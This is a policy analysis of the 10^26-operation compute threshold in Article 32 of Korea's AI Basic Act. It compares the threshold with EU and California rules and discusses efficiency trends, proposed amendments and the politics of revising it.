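Estimates of *g* vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

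| Estimate | Improvement per year | Compute needed in 2028 | Compute needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end (halves every 14 months) | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10^25 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, central (every 8 months) | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Threefold progress | 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
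| Ho and colleagues, fast end (every 5 months) | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

The highest figure is about eight times the lowest for 2028 and more than seventy times the lowest for 2030. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the required compute falls by 70 per cent in two years. But Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the past improvement came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. A developer with few chips may therefore catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

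Whether this drift justifies lowering the threshold depends on the purpose of Article 32. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips. Those companies will usually discover a dangerous ability first, and smaller ones will reproduce it later. The ministry can keep a high threshold if it mainly wants early warning of new dangers, but it has to lower the threshold every year if it wants everyone who offers a model with a known dangerous ability to manage that danger.

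A fixed threshold also covers more models as companies buy more chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models will have passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. The paper also tests a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far, and finds that it would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker favours thresholds that move this way. A relative threshold would keep the ministry's workload manageable, but a developer could find it harder to predict whether its next model would be covered, because that would depend on a competitor's training run.

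### How do the EU and California draw the line?

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as test results, model size and number of users. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

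California's revenue test for the heavier duties measures a company's ability to comply, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A start-up with investors' money but no sales could train the world's most capable model and still have only the lighter duties, while Korea has no revenue-based exemption from its safety duties.

| | Korea | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | At least 10^26 | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 |
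| Can a smaller model qualify? | No | Yes, if the Commission designates it | No |
| What can exclude a larger one? | Failing the condition on technology or on risk | The Commission accepting that it has no systemic risk | Nothing, but only developers with revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties |
| Who can change the number? | The government, by decree | The Commission, by delegated act | The state legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology from 2027 |

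The EU has the best design of the three because its threshold prompts an inquiry rather than deciding the outcome. However, the EU can designate smaller models only if officials notice them, and its lower threshold covers more companies. The EU's AI Act also lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to revise the threshold. The Korean government can revise its own just as easily, but none of the accounts of the decree mentions a regular review.

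Other governments are still working on their rules. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a summary by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. In November 2026, Australia announced plans for mandatory independent evaluations and a new regulator, but ZDNet Korea reports that the government has not yet decided which models to cover.

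These choices could influence Seoul, which took its threshold from abroad. Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, said in January that Korea was approaching the subject from "the most basic level of global consensus", according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

### What can Korea's two extra conditions correct?

The conditions on technology and risk can exclude a model that the compute test wrongly covers, such as the alloy model in the earlier example or a large chatbot that newer ones have surpassed. This addresses the industry's complaint that a big model is not always dangerous. If the ministry compares each model with the best available today, the second condition also works as a rough relative threshold.

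The conditions cannot extend the duties to a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and better algorithms and distillation will make such models more common. They therefore correct the less dangerous error, which is covering a low-risk model above the threshold.

They also weaken one of the main arguments for using compute, which is certainty. A developer can calculate its total and know that the duties don't apply if it is below 10^26. Above that, it still needs judgement to decide whether a risk is "broad and serious".

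### The study group

On 25 March 2026, two months after the Act took effect, the ministry held the first meeting of a study group on improving it. ZDNet Korea reported that the ministry listed five matters there that would require amending the Act, including basing the safety duties on actual risk instead of cumulative compute. The group has one panel for academics and legal experts, one for industry and one for civil society, each due to meet two or three times a month.

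The ministry presented the five as examples from earlier consultations, not a settled agenda, though people in the industry expected the discussion to stay close to them. It planned to have draft proposals from each panel in June and merge them in the third quarter. In the fourth, it would take the result to the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that coordinates AI policy, and begin the reform. It is unconfirmed whether the group has reached any conclusion on Article 32.

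Moving to a test of "actual risk" might increase the burden on the companies that asked for a more sensible test. The decree already has a condition on risk, so if the Assembly simply deleted the compute test, every developer of an advanced model would have to consider whether its AI could cause broad and serious harm. A start-up could no longer rule itself out with a simple calculation.

A risk-based rule would need tests that produce comparable results, and someone able to run them. Kim Myung-joo, the head of Korea's AI Safety Institute, told ZDNet Korea in November that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate a model, and that it needs to secure access before release through diplomacy and new rules. Testing also requires different specialists for different dangers, and testing AI agents takes more computing power than putting fixed questions to a chatbot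 because evaluators have to watch long tasks from start to finish and repeat them.

ITIF proposes instead that the institute test AI that companies have already deployed in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish the results, which would not require access before release. This would give the ministry better evidence about hiring software and medical systems than any compute figure could. It suits the largest models less well, because the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon is not confined to one sector, and the harm may be irreversible by the time anyone tests the model. Such testing could supplement Article 32 but would be a poor replacement for it.

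The study group would do best to keep compute as the first test and extend the duties to models that score above a set level on dangerous abilities. The developer of a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would then have duties only after a test had given a specific reason for concern.

### Should the number be lower?

On 21 December 2025, before the Act took effect, the National Human Rights Commission, a state body that advises the government, recommended lowering the threshold in the draft decree to 10^25, according to a joint statement by 15 Korean civil society groups, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025). The groups supported the change and objected that no AI in Korea reached 10^26. The final decree kept the threshold at 10^26.

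A lower threshold would make the safety duties more likely to apply to Korean companies. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, a thousand B200 chips need about 129 days to perform 10^25 operations. The teams in the state's foundation model project could therefore reach a 10^25 threshold between two of their half-yearly evaluations.

That is also why the ministry is unlikely to accept the idea, which would impose safety duties on the companies it is paying to catch up with the United States and China. One training run at 10^25 operations costs about $9 million under the earlier assumptions. A medium-sized company could afford that, so the rule would no longer apply only to the largest companies. The two extra conditions would still exclude many models trained at that level. The ministry could also require developers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to report their compute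 and their most serious risks, and reserve the full duties for those above 10^26.

The commission's other recommendations mostly concern high-impact AI, but one would indirectly affect Article 32 by restricting the exclusion for defence and national security. That exclusion lets the heads of the intelligence service, the defence ministry and the police designate AI as outside the Act, so a military model could exceed 10^26 operations without having any Article 32 duties.

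### Could the state choose the models itself?

Kim Sung-won's August bill would let the state designate high-risk models, so it could cover a dangerous model of any size. Its sponsors focus on cyberattacks and want to protect critical infrastructure.

The state would need to know which models to designate. As of October, Korea had no access to Mythos, so officials would probably have to rely on foreign tests or on what the developer published. A designation would also come after somebody had noticed the danger, whereas a compute threshold applies during training. An American company could more easily claim discrimination over a decision about its own model than over a threshold that applies to everyone. The power to designate would work best as an addition to the threshold, with published criteria and a right to reply.

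Kim's bill is one of nine amendments to the Act that members proposed between 22 June and 3 August. Three deal with safety or security:

| Lead sponsor | Proposed | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Sung-won (People Power Party) | 3 August | The state can designate and manage high-risk models |
| Kim Hyun (Democratic Party) | 25 June | Operators must set an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems |
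| Chae Hyun-il (Democratic Party) | 21 July | Public bodies must review security and control access before using AI |

The others deal with matters such as training data, labels, workers' rights and the protection of children. According to 안, two of the nine were in public notice on 7 August, when anyone can comment, and seven were before the Assembly's science and ICT committee. 안 does not specify which were at which stage, and whether any of the three in the table has moved since then is unconfirmed. None of them would change the 10^26 figure, as 안 describes them.

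Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026) reports that the Federation of Korean Industries, a business group, also asked in October for 19 changes to the Act. It objected to regulating a company's internal AI in the same way as AI for customers. That objection is reasonable for a program that sorts invoices, but if lawmakers wrote an exemption for internal AI too broadly, it would also cover a frontier model with access to its developer's own servers.

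### Should the safety notice wait?

BSA asked the ministry on 24 August to postpone the notice until the study group finishes its review and the resulting amendments are final, and then to consult again on a revised draft. Besides objecting to the rules on modified models and incident reports, BSA argues that the notice would require companies to build procedures for duties that may soon change. It also expects the study group to consider whether compute is still the right test, and says the ministry would prejudge the answer by issuing a binding notice first.

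The second argument is stronger than the first. Detailed rules on which operations count would be wasted if the Assembly stopped using compute as the test a year later. But a company above 10^26 would need a risk assessment and an incident team under almost any version of the law, and many such companies already prepare similar documents for the EU or California.

BSA's proposal also has no end date. The Assembly could take years to amend Article 32, or never do so, while the Act and the decree remain in force. The ministry could instead adopt a short notice now, covering definitions, the filing procedure and reporting rules, and leave the disputed counting questions until the group has finished. A fixed review date in 2027 would reassure companies that the first version was not permanent.

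### How likely is a change?

Minister Bae's public position makes stricter rules less likely. In September 2026, after the heads of leading American AI companies had joined calls for slower development, Bae said that Korea was in no position to slow down (서울신문, 2026). He spoke of "speed responsibility" instead of "speed control", meaning that safety measures should let Korea develop AI faster. 정 (2026), in *[이슈플러스] AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'* describes Korea's dilemma: it has to catch up with the United States and China, but countries may also come to compete on their ability to evaluate and control AI.

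Bae's remark was not about the threshold and does not rule out a better one. A rule that asks a developer to assess its model without delaying the release fits his slogan quite well. But a minister who wants Korean companies to move faster has little reason to bring them under Article 32 by lowering the threshold. The rules that 서울신문 reports his ministry is working on are guidelines for high-impact AI, which the ministry plans to publish by mid-2027.

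Officials are also cautious about adding rules. Choi Woo-seok, who heads the ministry's AI safety and trust support division, said at a forum in the Assembly in March that regulation is hard to undo and needs careful design, ZDNet Korea reported. Kim Kyeong-man told reporters in January that the Act was not perfect and that the ministry would work on amending it while it was in force, according to SBS.

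On 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, with separate legislation for defence and security, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. That makes an amendment to Article 32 more likely than a separate Korean law on frontier AI, but it does not indicate what the amendment would change. In mid-November, ZDNet Korea still gave the same three conditions.

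The 10^26 figure will therefore probably survive into 2027. Compute is less secure as the measure, because the ministry has already said the Assembly might replace it, and both the industry and ITIF want it dropped. A power to designate smaller models also has a reasonable chance of being adopted, since it would address fears about models like Mythos without adding duties for most Korean firms. Pressure to decide will increase once the planned frontier AI project begins training, because a Korean developer may then reach 10^26 for the first time.
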